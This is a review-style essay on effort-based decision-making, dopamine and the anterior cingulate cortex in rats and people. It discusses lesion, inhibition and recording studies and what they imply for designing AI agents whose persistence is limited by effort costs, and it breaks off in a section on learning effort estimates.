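# Effort costs, dopamine and the anterior cingulate cortex as limits on an agent's persistence

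## Measuring how hard and how long an agent will work

Effort-based decision-making means weighing a reward against the work it takes to get it. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it mostly in rats and mice, which will climb a barrier or press a lever many times for good food but eventually give up. Damage to certain parts of the brain changes when they give up, as do drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other.

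For people who work on AI safety, these experiments raise the question of whether engineers could build a system that stops trying when a goal takes too much effort. An agent that counts only the reward has no reason to abandon a goal, however much time or computing power it uses, but in theory it would have one if it also counted what it used. Engineers would first need a way to measure that effort. Animal researchers have been measuring effort for decades, and have sometimes discovered that their experiments measured something else.

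A designer might want to limit which goals a system takes up, how fast or forcefully it pursues them (vigor), or how long it pursues a goal before stopping or switching (persistence). Salamone and Correa (2023), in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation*, make a similar distinction in animals between the direction, intensity and persistence of motivated behavior. The distinction matters because a cap on speed, for example, would not stop a system from working slowly on the same goal for a year.

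### The basic rule and the parts of the brain

A simple subtraction captures the decision:

value = expected reward − effort cost − opportunity cost

Expected reward is the size of the reward times the chance of getting it. Effort cost is how much the work required for an action lowers that action's value to the agent. Opportunity cost is the value the agent could have gained by spending the same time or resources on something else.

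Suppose a rat can climb a barrier to reach four food pellets or walk unobstructed to two. If the effort cost of the climb is equivalent to one pellet, climbing is better by 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 pellet, and the rat climbs. If the effort cost is 2.5 pellets, the difference is 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the rat walks to the two pellets. The experimenter could produce the same switch by leaving the effort cost at 1 and putting 3.5 pellets on the unobstructed side, since 4 − 1 − 3.5 is also −0.5. Experimenters can observe only the rat's choice, so they need extra tests to work out which term has changed.

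The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is active when animals and people weigh effort and keep pursuing a goal. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum deep in the forebrain, is where a loss of dopamine most clearly reduces work for reward. Dopamine has a slowly changing background level (tonic) and brief bursts and dips (phasic).

Many models link phasic dopamine signals to prediction errors, which are the differences between an outcome and what the agent expected. The agent uses these errors to correct its expectations. Ihara, Shikano and colleagues (2024) model lever-pressing mice this way in *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*. If a mouse expects a reward of 0.5 and gets 1, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, its next expectation is 0.55.

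Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as the brain's. Steven Byrnes, who has written a series of blog posts on the safety of such systems, explains in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that the similarity is in the algorithms and need not include spiking neurons or other low-level details. He expects developers to leave out any parts of the brain they don't need, and the resulting system to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default. If he is right, we shouldn't assume that a brain-like system would balk at hard work the way a rat does, because developers would have to build in the effort cost.

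### The maze with a barrier

The example of the four pellets and the two comes from a real test in a T-maze, where a rat walks up the stem of the T and turns into one of two arms. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Salamone's laboratory developed, with four pellets behind a vertical barrier in one arm and two pellets, or none, in the other.

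*Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* describes the stages of training a rat needs before it can make a meaningful choice. On the first day the experimenters put rats into the maze in pairs and let them explore until they had eaten the eight bits of cereal in each arm. On the second day each rat went in alone, with one bit of cereal at the end of each goal arm, and the sessions continued until every rat could eat both within 150 seconds. In discrimination training, the rats then learned which arm held four times as much food as the other. During training the barrier in the rich arm rose from 10 to 20 to 30 cm, with a vertical face to climb and a 45° slope down the far side. The poor arm had a flat piece of the same material on its floor. Chemotherapy can damage the nerves in the paws, so without that flat piece a rat that was avoiding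 the feel of the barrier might have seemed to be avoiding the climb.

The score is the share of trials on which the rat goes for the larger reward. It mainly measures which goal the animal takes up, and it can mislead even about that. *Not all effort is equal* (Holec, Pirot and Euston, 2014) reports that in the first few trials, rats with ACC damage turned into the rich arm as often as healthy rats but climbed far less often. An experimenter who recorded only the final choice would have missed those initial turns. The barrier adds time as well as effort, because climbing is slower than walking. A single barrier height also tests only one level of effort, so it shows little about how steeply value falls as work increases.

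### Lever pressing with free food available

Experimenters can vary the required effort more easily with a lever. In the most common version, a hungry rat has a lever and a supply of ordinary laboratory chow. Five presses (a fixed-ratio 5 schedule, or FR5) deliver a pellet that the rat prefers to chow. A well-trained rat gets most of its food by pressing and eats only a little chow. The experimenters record both, so they can tell whether a rat that presses less has stopped wanting food or has switched to the food that takes less effort. When they interfere with dopamine, rats press less and eat more chow.

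Rats divide their time between pressing and eating chow, however, so a drop in total presses could mean that a rat pressed more slowly or that it pressed at the usual speed but took more breaks. Timing each press distinguishes the two. Salamone and Correa report such an analysis, in which a dopamine-depleting drug only slightly reduced vigor, measured as the speed of pressing within each run of five, but substantially increased the number of long pauses, when the rats ate chow.

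Another version offers two levers, one that gives two pellets for a single press and one that gives four pellets for 2, 5, 10 or 20 presses. This comes closer to putting a number on effort. If a rat picks the two levers equally often when the larger reward takes ten presses, it is treating nine extra presses as worth two extra pellets, or about 0.22 pellets a press. That figure assumes that every press takes the same effort, though the twentieth may well take more than the second. It also doesn't separate effort from time, since ten presses take longer than one.

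### The progressive-ratio schedule

In a progressive-ratio schedule, each time the animal earns a reward, the next one requires more work, until the animal stops. The highest requirement the animal reaches is its breakpoint. Of the standard tests, this one comes closest to measuring persistence, and researchers often report the breakpoint as a single score for motivation.

Ihara and colleagues, working with mice, and González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, working with rats, use the same formula for the number of presses n at step i:

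n = 5e^(i/5) − 5

They round the result to the nearest whole number. At step 1 the formula gives 5 × 1.221 − 5, or about 1.1, so the animal presses once. At step 5 it gives 5 × 2.718 − 5, or about 8.6, which rounds to 9. The first fifteen steps require 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32, 40, 50, 62, 77 and 95 presses. *Cocaine self-administration in adult female and male rhesus monkeys*, where the reward is a drug injection, credits its formula to *Progressive Ratio Schedules in Drug Self-Administration Studies in Rats* (Richardson and Roberts, 1996).

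| Step | Presses for this reward | Total presses so far, at one reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 32 | 126 |
| 15 | 95 | 450 |

The quantity n + 5 grows by a factor of e^(1/5), about 1.22, at every step. The first few rewards therefore take very few responses, and after that the requirement rises by somewhat more than a fifth each time. This lets the experimenter test a wide range of requirements in one session, but it also spaces the possible scores unevenly. One more completed step moves the breakpoint from 6 to 9 near the bottom of the scale and from 77 to 95 near the top, so a group average depends heavily on the few animals that go furthest.

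Laboratories that use the same formula to raise the press requirement can define breakpoint differently. Ihara and colleagues raise the requirement after every pellet and use the last ratio the mouse completed. González and colleagues raise it after every five pellets and use the highest ratio the rat left incomplete. An animal that quits as soon as the requirement reaches 32 presses would thus score 25 in the first laboratory and 32 in the second. By then the mouse would have made 94 presses for nine pellets, while the rat would have made 470 presses for 45 pellets and would be much more tired and much less hungry.

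The rule for ending a session can also make the breakpoint depend on vigor, not just persistence. In an example session from Ihara and colleagues, a mouse earned 17 pellets before the 60-minute limit ended the session. Step 17 requires 145 presses, which would be recorded as the mouse's breakpoint even though it had not given up. A faster mouse that was no more willing to continue would have scored higher in the same hour. Salamone and colleagues use a different rule, under which the lever stops delivering pellets once a rat has gone two minutes without earning one. Under that rule, with the formula above, a rat would need to make almost 0.8 presses a second to complete the 95-press step.

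*Role of the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex and Ventral Tegmental Area* partly avoids this problem by using a session of only 16 minutes to limit fatigue and fullness. Each press earns a reward in the first minute. The number of presses required then rises every minute, up to 140, and presses toward an unfinished ratio count toward the next one. The short session gives a cleaner measure of how hard rats work, but they no longer reach a point where they stop pressing altogether, so the test provides little information about when they would quit.

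Salamone and colleagues object to reading a breakpoint as a measure of how rewarding the food is. Raising the lever on the wall makes each press more awkward and lowers breakpoints, although the food stays the same. Their laboratory also tested eight rats for two weeks on a progressive ratio alone and then for two weeks with chow freely available in the chamber. The rats pressed markedly less when they had the chow, although the lever and the pellets had not changed. How much effort an agent will tolerate for one goal depends on what else it could be doing, so a persistence score from a bare test chamber may not apply in a setting with many alternatives.

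A breakpoint also reduces a session of about an hour to one number. In a study by Ihara and colleagues, mice spent part of the session poking their noses into the food tray before they had earned anything. A low dose of methamphetamine made them do this more often without changing the breakpoint.

### Tests with people

The best-known human version is the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, or EEfRT. *Worth the 'EEfRT'?* describes trials in which participants choose between an easy task and a hard one, each done by pressing a button to fill a bar on a screen. The easy task requires 30 presses in 7 seconds with the dominant index finger, and the hard task requires 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand. In the version that *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions* tested, the easy task pays €1 and the hard task pays between €1.21 and €4.30. The screen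 shows beforehand whether a success has a 12, 50 or 88 percent chance of paying out.

By changing the probability of reward, the experimenter can vary the expected reward while keeping the work fixed. At €4.30 and 88 percent, the hard task is worth about €2.90 more on average than the easy one. At 12 percent, the difference is about 40 cents for the same 70 extra presses. A person who ignores this difference is not weighing effort against reward according to the rule.

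The two tasks require nearly the same pressing speed, about 4.3 presses a second for the easy one and 4.8 for the hard one. The hard task is harder because it uses an awkward finger and lasts three times as long. Participants in the second study had one 15-minute block to win as much as they could. If the hard task pays €1.21, it earns about 6 cents per second of pressing, compared with 14 for the easy one (leaving out the screens between trials, and with equal odds of payment). At that reward, even someone who loved pressing buttons would choose the easy task if they wanted to maximize their winnings. A low count of hard choices might therefore reflect a high effort cost or an accurate view of the opportunity cost.

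Hand strength and dexterity are another problem. Making 100 presses in 21 seconds is harder for some people than for others, so a task meant to measure willingness partly measures physical ability unless the difficulty is adjusted for each person. *A measure of event-related potentials (ERP) indices of motivation during cycling* first measured the maximum number of presses each person could manage and set the difficulty from that.

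Other tasks vary force, often by having people squeeze a grip. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which people with early Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, squeezed less hard than healthy people. The gap was widest when the reward was small. Muscle weakness ought to show just as much when the reward is large, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Grip force is a fairly direct measure of vigor, but it doesn't measure how long someone would keep squeezing.

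For mental effort, experimenters offer a choice between an easy task for a small reward and a harder one, for instance with more to hold in memory, for a larger reward. People usually make more mistakes on harder mental tasks, so someone may reasonably decline because likely failure lowers the expected reward, even if they don't mind the effort. These tests are probably the closest to the designer's problem, since software uses computation rather than muscle. They are also the least settled in animals. Periche-Tomas and colleagues doubt that the rodent versions fully capture the weighing of costs and benefits that defines cognitive effort.

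### Ruling out other explanations

An animal that starts choosing the easy option after a lesion or a drug may do so for reasons other than a change in effort cost. It may have lost its appetite or the strength to climb, forgotten where the better food is, or come to dislike waiting.

The equal-effort control deals with several of them at once. The experimenter puts the same barrier in both arms, so both options take the same work, and checks whether the choice changes. *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* used this control on rats with damage on one side of a frontal region that includes the ACC. These rats had avoided the barrier when it stood only in the arm with the larger reward. With equal barriers in both arms, all of them went back to choosing the larger reward.

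The subtraction shows why this is informative. Take the rat whose effort cost for the climb is 2.5 pellets. With one barrier, choosing the four pellets means giving up the two in the easy arm, so their net value is 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5. With a barrier in each arm, the smaller reward is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is worse than staying put, so the opportunity cost drops to zero and the four pellets are worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The rat should now climb for the four, even though climbing is as unpleasant as before. A rat that had forgotten which arm was which would have no such reason to change its choice, and a rat that could not climb would get nothing from either arm. In earlier work from the same group, on rats with damage on both sides of the brain, the experimenters then removed the second barrier, and the rats returned to the easy arm. This guards against the possibility that they had recovered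 in the meantime.

Two simpler tests back this up. If an animal still prefers four pellets to two when neither arm has a barrier, it can tell the arms apart and wants the larger amount. If it climbs a barrier to reach four pellets when the other arm is empty, it is physically able to climb.

Experimenters need to check separately for changes in appetite. The most direct check is to offer both foods free and see whether the animal eats as much as before and still prefers the same one. Experimenters can also make rats less hungry. Rats that have eaten before the session press less and eat less chow, as do rats on appetite-suppressing drugs. An animal that presses less but eats more chow does not fit that pattern. Comparing ratio sizes can also help distinguish reduced appetite from the effects of dopamine loss. Salamone and Correa describe a comparison over requirements of 1, 4, 16 and 64 presses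 in which feeding beforehand reduced pressing much more than dopamine loss did on the one-press schedule, but less on the 64-press schedule. In progressive-ratio tests, an animal may stop because it is full. *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use* checks for this with a 15-minute session at one press per pellet straight after the main test. The rats pressed at the same rate whatever size of reward they had just been working for, so fullness was unlikely to explain the differences in their breakpoints.

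Delay is the hardest confound to remove, because nearly every way of adding work also adds time. The equal-effort control doesn't separate the two, since equal barriers take equally long. One solution starts with a schedule that requires little work, in which the first press after an interval of, for example, 30, 60 or 120 seconds brings the food. The experimenter then requires five or ten presses at the end of the interval. At about a second per press, roughly the pace of Ihara's mice, this multiplies the work but lengthens the wait by ten seconds at most. Loss of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens hardly affects performance on the plain interval schedule but disrupts it on the one with added presses, so dislike of waiting is a poor explanation for the effect.

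Even a full set of controls doesn't distinguish between two reasons an animal may turn to easier options. Salamone and Correa point out that the work itself may seem more demanding, or the animal may perceive its own capacity for work as smaller. A rat facing equal barriers would behave the same way in both cases. In an artificial agent, the penalty for each unit of effort and the agent's estimate of how much effort it has available would be separate quantities. A designer who changed one while meaning to change the other could get the right behavior in testing for the wrong reason.

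## Finding what the anterior cingulate cortex contributes

Rats with a damaged ACC turn down work that healthy rats do readily. This makes the ACC an obvious place for a designer to look for the brain's limit on effort, but it is also evidence against the idea that the ACC simply supplies the effort cost. If it did, rats without it should ignore that cost and work harder than healthy rats.

### The first lesion experiments

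In *The Role of Rat Medial Frontal Cortex in Effort-Based Decision Making*, Walton, Bannerman and Rushworth (2002) trained rats on the T-maze with a barrier in front of the larger reward. Before surgery, the rats climbed the barrier on almost every trial. The experimenters then targeted the medial frontal cortex with a toxin that kills neurons by overexciting them. This strip of tissue on the inner surface of the frontal lobes includes the ACC and two neighboring areas, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. After surgery, the rats took the small, unobstructed reward on almost every trial.

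In the equal-effort control, the same rats chose the larger reward again, so they still knew where it was and could still climb. They also went back to climbing a single barrier when Walton and colleagues lowered it or widened the gap between the two rewards. Holec and colleagues report that the rewards changed from four against two to five against one.

These choices put rough bounds on how much food a rat would give up to avoid the climb after surgery. A rat that prefers two pellets in the open to four behind a barrier is giving up two pellets to avoid climbing. If it then climbs for five pellets when the alternative is one, it won't give up four. Before surgery, the rats wouldn't give up even two. This comparison assumes that a rat values its fifth pellet as much as its first. The lesioned rats therefore still weighed food against work, but they wanted more food for the same climb. Walton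 and colleagues describe this as a shift in the rats' decision criterion.

Holec and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 35.6 cm ramp and a chocolate-flavored drink as the reward. Nine rats had lesions largely confined to the ACC, and eight had sham surgery, in which the surgeons open the skull but inject no toxin. On the last day of training, the lesion group climbed for the larger reward on 85.6 percent of trials. On the first day of testing after surgery, they climbed on 24 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for the sham group. The standard deviation among the lesioned rats was about 30 percentage points, so some were still climbing fairly often.

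Their equal-effort control gave a less clear result than the one in 2002. With the ramp in both arms, both groups chose the larger reward more often, but the lesioned rats still chose it less often than the other group. Holec and colleagues suspect that over many trials these rats had formed a habit of choosing the easy arm. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions*, described in the previous section, rats with damage on one side also still chose the larger reward less often than the other groups after three days of equal barriers, so the experimenters added two more days to see if the difference would disappear. A habit that takes days to break would explain both results. The lesions may also have impaired decision-making in some way unrelated to effort.

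### Narrowing down the region and the kind of work

The 2002 lesions destroyed three areas at once. The following year, the same Oxford group damaged the ACC in some rats and the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex in others. Only the rats with ACC lesions switched to the easy arm, which they chose on nearly every trial. The others kept climbing, as healthy controls did.

The experimenters then gave the same animals a memory task in which they had to learn a rule for responding to a sample they had just seen. This time the prelimbic-infralimbic group had trouble learning the rule, while the ACC group learned about as well as the controls. If the ACC lesions had simply done more damage, the ACC group should have done worse on both tasks.

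ACC damage also doesn't make rats avoid every kind of cost. Holec and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with ACC lesions were as willing as healthy rats to wait for a larger reward. Damage to the nucleus accumbens or to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, did affect rats' willingness to wait. A designer therefore could not count on a copy of the ACC to make an agent sensitive to delays.

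Even with physical work, the results depend on the task. Walton, Groves and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing the role of the anterior cingulate cortex*, replaced the maze with two levers, one giving four pellets for many presses and the other giving two pellets for less work. Rats with ACC lesions chose the four-pellet lever less often than sham-operated rats but pressed no more slowly, so the lesions changed the rats' choices without reducing their vigor. The time a rat took to finish its presses also did not predict which lever it would choose. In the same experiment, other rats with dopamine depleted in the nucleus accumbens kept choosing the four pellets but were slower to start each trial.

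On a progressive-ratio schedule, ACC lesions have had less effect. Holec and colleagues cite a study by Schweimer and Hauber in which lesioned rats reached the same breakpoint as normal ones. This result counts against the idea that the lesions increase effort costs. Suppose a rat stops pressing when the effort needed for the next pellet outweighs the pellet's value. If the effort of each press offsets the value of 0.02 pellets, the rat should stop when the next pellet requires about 50 presses. If the lesion doubles the effort cost, it should stop at about 25. One possible explanation is that ACC damage matters mainly when an easier reward is available, as in the T-maze and the two-lever task but not on an ordinary progressive ratio.

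Holec and colleagues tried a different kind of physical effort, in which rats pushed down a seesaw lever with weights on the far end. They ran three versions:

| Weight on the high-reward lever | Rats tested (lesion, sham) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of body weight | 10, 9 | Both groups chose the heavy lever nearly every time |
| 40 percent of body weight | 6, 6 | Four lesioned rats behaved like controls; two nearly stopped choosing the heavy lever |
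| Rising in steps from nothing to 50 percent, with no earlier practice at lifting | 12, 12 | Both groups gave up at about the same rate |

The lightest weight was probably too easy to reveal a difference. The heavy weight was so hard that only 12 of 20 rats got through training, leaving two very small groups. Video of the two lesioned rats that gave up showed them going to the heavy lever in the first 10 to 20 trials but failing to push it all the way down, as the reward required. They may have stopped because they had learned that trying wouldn't get them the reward.

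The version with rising weights is the most convincing of the three because it used the most rats, it was their first test after surgery, and the weights clearly deterred both groups. Holec and colleagues conclude that rats probably don't need the ACC to decide whether lifting a weight is worthwhile.

They also tested what they call courage by removing the walls and floorboards of the high-reward arm, leaving a wire mesh bridge. With the lights on, the bridge deterred both groups about equally. Over the first session, the sham rats got used to it and increased their high-reward choices from 32 percent in the first ten trials to 67 percent in the last ten, while the lesioned rats showed no significant improvement.

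It is not clear why a lesion would stop a rat from climbing but not from lifting. The lesions may cause a subtle movement problem that makes climbing harder. The equal-effort control can't rule this out, because climbing would then be harder in both arms. Holec and colleagues take this possibility more seriously than the explanation that a rat can see a ramp but has to remember how heavy a lever is. They doubt that explanation because the lesioned rats approached the ramp before turning back.

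### Dopamine within the ACC

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibers to the ACC as well as to the nucleus accumbens. In *The mesocortical dopamine projection to anterior cingulate cortex*, Walton, Croxson and colleagues removed the dopamine from the ACC of rats but left its other neurons in place. The rats still climbed a barrier for the larger reward. When the experimenters changed the barrier's height and the reward sizes, these rats adjusted their choices as much as the controls did.

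Researchers at another laboratory reported the opposite in 2005. They injected the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into the ACC, and the rats became less willing to climb. Staining showed that the injections had destroyed almost all the fibers containing an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine.

The two results may be compatible, because 6-hydroxydopamine also kills neurons that release noradrenaline, a related chemical. Those neurons contain the same enzyme, so the stain can't show which type has been lost. So the 2005 experimenters attributed their result to catecholamines, the chemical family that includes both dopamine and noradrenaline. Surgeons can protect noradrenaline neurons by first giving the rat desipramine, which keeps the toxin out of them. The Oxford group used desipramine in its later study of one-sided lesions. If it also used the drug in the ACC experiment and the other laboratory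 did not, the loss of noradrenaline could explain the reluctance to climb. The toxin may also have destroyed a larger share of the fibers in one laboratory than in the other. Removing each chemical separately would settle the question.

Killing the ACC's own neurons has a large and repeatable effect on climbing, but the effect of removing its dopamine is disputed. The dopamine that matters for effort probably acts mostly outside the ACC.

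### Disconnecting the ACC from the nucleus accumbens

The ACC could still affect effort by sending signals to the nucleus accumbens. *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* describes a disconnection experiment in which Hauber and Sommer tested this. Each half of the brain has its own ACC and accumbens, and most connections between them stay within that half. Damaging the ACC on the left and the accumbens on the right leaves the rat with one working copy of each, but no working pair in either half. Damaging both on the left causes the same amount of damage but leaves the pair on the right working.

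Rats with the two regions damaged on opposite sides of the brain became less willing to climb, but rats with both damaged on the same side did not. Both groups lost the same amount of tissue, so the difference suggests that the two regions have to communicate.

The Oxford group ran a similar experiment but got a less clear result. They destroyed the medial frontal cortex on one side and depleted dopamine in the accumbens or midbrain on the same or opposite side. All 21 lesioned rats became reluctant to climb, including those with both lesions on the same side. Before surgery, every group had climbed on more than 75 percent of trials. At the start of testing after surgery, the lesioned groups averaged less than 20 percent. Seven sham-operated rats averaged 72 percent over the whole test.

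In a second experiment, damage to the medial frontal cortex on one side was enough on its own to change rats' choices. A one-sided loss of dopamine in the midbrain made rats turn more in one direction but did not change their choices. The Oxford lesions also included the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex, whereas Hauber and Sommer had targeted the ACC. The larger lesions may have left too little working tissue for the same-side comparison to be useful. The disconnection result still stands, but it depends on how much of the frontal cortex the surgeons remove.

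The one-sided lesions also had a greater effect when the larger reward was on the side opposite the damage. If the lesion had raised the cost of all effort, a rat should have avoided barriers on its left and right equally. The medial frontal cortex seems to help a rat evaluate particular actions in particular places.

### Inhibiting the ACC for two seconds

Lesions are permanent, and rats usually recover for a week or two before testing, so other brain regions may have begun to compensate. Holec and colleagues note that in the 2002 study, practice after surgery could get lesioned rats to climb again. González and colleagues avoided the delay before testing by switching the ACC off for a moment at a time. They used a virus to give ACC neurons a light-sensitive protein and ran optical fibers into the region so a green laser could silence those neurons. Control rats received a virus without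 the protein and the same laser treatment.

The rats worked on a progressive-ratio schedule for sucrose pellets. Each time a pellet dropped, the laser came on for up to two seconds, stopping early if the rat picked up the pellet or pressed the lever. González and colleagues chose this moment because their laboratory had previously recorded a burst of ACC activity as rats collected a reward they preferred.

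When only sucrose was available, the inhibited rats' breakpoints were an estimated 33 presses lower than the controls' in the statistical model. They made about 2,200 fewer presses over the session. They collected their pellets as quickly as the controls, which suggests that they still wanted the sucrose. The laser was off while they pressed, so a direct effect on their movements is unlikely to explain the drop.

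The samples were small, with only six inhibited rats and five controls taking the effort test. The laser may also not have caused the whole difference between the groups. In sessions without it, the total number of presses did not differ significantly, but the p-value was 0.09 with only eleven animals, so the inhibited group may have been somewhat less inclined to press from the start. González and colleagues analyzed the sessions with and without the laser separately, but a direct test of whether the gap between the groups widened when the laser was on would have been stronger.

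They also say that the drop in effort depended on whether another food was available, but the analysis found no significant evidence that free chow changed the gap between the groups. Both groups pressed less in the test with chow in the chamber, and the inhibited rats pressed less than the controls with or without it. If inhibition does reduce pressing even without chow, that undermines the suggestion that the ACC matters only when there is an easier option. It also conflicts with Schweimer and Hauber's unchanged breakpoints, unless their rats had learned to manage without an ACC by the time of the test.

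González and colleagues also gave rats a task that took almost no effort. Rats chose between a lever that delivered food half the time and one that delivered it only a fifth of the time but was followed by a sound signaling whether food was coming. When the laser had silenced the ACC during some of the ten-second gaps between trials, rats checked the food tray less often during the sound that guaranteed food. Silencing the ACC during the sound itself had no significant effect. González and colleagues argue that in both tasks the rats were less able to keep pursuing a worthwhile goal, a function they call "stay-on-goal". Checking a tray takes a rat very little effort, so this result is hard to explain as a change in effort cost.

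### Recording from the ACC while rats decide

Damaging or silencing a region shows whether behavior depends on it but not what its neurons were signaling. Härmson, Grennan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice*, recorded from the ACC and four other regions at once while rats considered one offer at a time. A rat held its nose in a port and heard a sound indicating the size of the reward at the far end of a corridor, which could be none, small, medium or large. It could then run down the corridor to collect the reward or stay out and wait for the next offer. To vary the effort, the experimenters changed the number of barriers in the corridor about every 20 trials.

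The rats accepted more offers when the reward was larger and fewer when there were more barriers. In the four rats with implants, some neurons in every region changed their firing with the size of the reward, the amount of effort or the decision the rat was about to make. Neurons that tracked reward or choice were less common in the ACC than in the dorsomedial striatum and the area around the subthalamic nucleus, both deeper in the brain. Most regions carried signals about effort before the sound played, which makes sense because the barriers were already there.

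Härmson and colleagues argue that these results count against the common view that the cortex works out costs and benefits and sends the result to deeper regions, which start the action. Their recordings show that other regions carry the same kind of information about effort as the ACC, so a rat with an ACC lesion probably still knows something about the cost. The recordings don't show what would happen without the ACC, since a neuron can carry information that the animal never uses. The implanted rats turned back after entering the corridor on only about 7 percent of trials, so the experiment is mainly about how rats take up a goal and shows little about how they keep going.

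### Cost or commitment

The ACC's role has two main interpretations. On the cost account, the ACC represents how much work an action will take, or what the action is worth after subtracting that work. On the commitment account, the ACC keeps an animal on its chosen course when something pushes the animal to stop.

Two versions of the cost account could explain why losing the ACC makes rats work less. In one, described by Holec and colleagues, the ACC signals how much effort is coming so that other systems can prepare. Without that signal, a rat reaches the barrier unprepared and picks something easier. In the other, the ACC calculates the net value of each action, and damage might cause the rat to give too little weight to the reward or too much to the work.

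Choices in the T-maze can't distinguish the two accounts. If the lesion raises the cost of climbing from 1 pellet to 2.5, the net value of the climb falls from 1 to −0.5, as in the earlier example. If instead the climb always costs 2.5 pellets, but a healthy ACC adds a push worth 1.5 to whatever the rat has set out to do, the net value is 4 − 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 for the healthy rat and −0.5 for the lesioned one. Under both accounts, the lesioned rat also climbs for five pellets against one, since 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

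The accounts differ over when a rat should fail. Holec and colleagues used videos of the first session after surgery to count how often rats turned into the high-reward arm, whether or not they then climbed. In the first ten trials, the lesioned rats turned in 71 percent of the time but climbed only 7 percent of the time, or after about one turn in ten. Sham rats climbed after more than nine turns in ten, with rates of 89 percent for turning in and 83 percent for climbing. Many of the lesioned rats put their paws on the ramp as if to start climbing, then backed away.

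This is the best evidence for the commitment account, but a supporter of the cost account could reply that the rats had spent weeks before surgery learning to turn that way. They may have turned that way from habit and weighed up the climb only when they reached it. Over the session they began to turn into the easy arm first, as they would if they were learning from each failure that the climb was no longer worth it.

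Varying the ramp's height is another way to compare the accounts. If a lesion multiplies the cost of effort, it should matter more as the ramp gets higher, whereas losing a fixed push should matter about equally at every height. Holec and colleagues raised the ramp every ten trials, from the floor to 50.8 cm. Excluding trials with no ramp, they found that the lesioned rats climbed somewhat less overall, with borderline statistical significance, but that their climbing didn't fall off any faster with height than the sham rats' did. That is closer to what a fixed push predicts. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the rats had had several days of practice since surgery and the sham rats did unusually badly when there was no ramp.

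Earlier recordings give mixed evidence. Holec and colleagues cite one study in which ACC neurons did not distinguish between the options while rats were choosing but clearly signaled effort just before the rats exerted it. They cite another in which ACC neurons responded selectively to whichever arm offered the better trade-off between reward and effort. Hu (2021) adds some support for the cost account from experiments on budgets. Ten presses use a tenth of a rat's budget if it has a hundred presses but half if it has twenty, and Hu concludes that rodents need the ACC to take this purchasing power into account. If the ACC only kept animals going, it would not obviously be needed for that calculation.

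*Hierarchical control over effortful behavior by rodent medial frontal cortex* (2014) presents a computational model that combines elements of both accounts. It uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent groups actions that serve the same goal and learns the value of the group. In the T-maze, turning into the arm, climbing the barrier and eating would all belong to one task. The model's ACC uses reward information to select a task, then directs the striatum as it chooses individual actions. When the rat reaches the barrier, the ACC still supports the whole task, including eating the food at the end. Without that support, the choice between climbing and turning around depends on the value of each action alone, which favors turning around because climbing is harder.

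The model's simulations reproduce the effects of medial prefrontal lesions on both physical and cognitive effort. This gives the model some support, but less than a successful prediction would, because it was built to account for the effects of such damage. The model also offers a natural explanation for why some rats put their paws on the ramp and then back away.

On balance, the commitment account explains more of what happens after a rat has started on a goal, the stage that matters most for limiting persistence. But the evidence for it comes largely from one set of rescored videos and an inhibition experiment with eleven rats, and the account doesn't explain why lesioned rats push weighted levers as readily as healthy ones. The ACC may well do some of what each account proposes.

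### Why a designer needs to know which is right

Suppose an engineer builds a component modeled on the ACC, with a setting that controls how strongly it affects the rest of the system. Turning the setting up should make the agent quit sooner if the component represents cost, but persist longer if it sustains commitment. A team that was wrong about which of these the ACC does could make its system more persistent while trying to make it less so.

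The engineer could find out which kind of component they had built by adding extra work at different times. If the agent learns about the work before it picks a goal, its choice shows how it weighs effort. Adding the work when the agent is halfway through tests whether something is holding it to its plan. The engineer couldn't tell the two kinds of component apart by looking only at which goals the agent takes up.

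Removing the component would not simply remove a cost either. If it did, the rat in the earlier example would value the climb at 4 − 0 − 2 = 2 pellets and climb more eagerly, but rats without an ACC climb less eagerly. They still wait for delayed rewards and push heavy levers, and they go back to climbing when the easier option is poor enough. Removing the component might therefore not produce an agent that gives up easily in general. An artificial agent that behaved like these rats would drop a hard goal when something easier was available, but could keep working on it when nothing was.

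## Teaching an agent what effort costs

A rat that has never climbed a barrier can't know how hard the climb will be. It has to find out by trying, and its first guess may be wrong. Effort models can handle this with the same prediction-error rule they use for reward, applied to the effort a job takes:

E ← E + α(effort spent − E)

E is the expected effort, α is the learning rate, and the part in parentheses is the effort prediction error. A positive error means the job was harder than the agent expected.

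Suppose an agent can press a lever for four pellets or get two pellets without working. It doesn't know how many presses the four pellets require. It starts by expecting ten, and its learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Expected presses | Presses made | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | +5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12 | −5.5 | 14.75 |

An artificial agent multiplies its estimate of the work by an effort price, λ, and subtracts the result from the expected reward. If λ is 0.1 pellets per press, the effort cost going into the third trial is 1.75 pellets. The lever is still better by 4 − 1.75 − 2 = 0.25 pellets, so the agent presses it and discovers that the job now takes only 12 presses.

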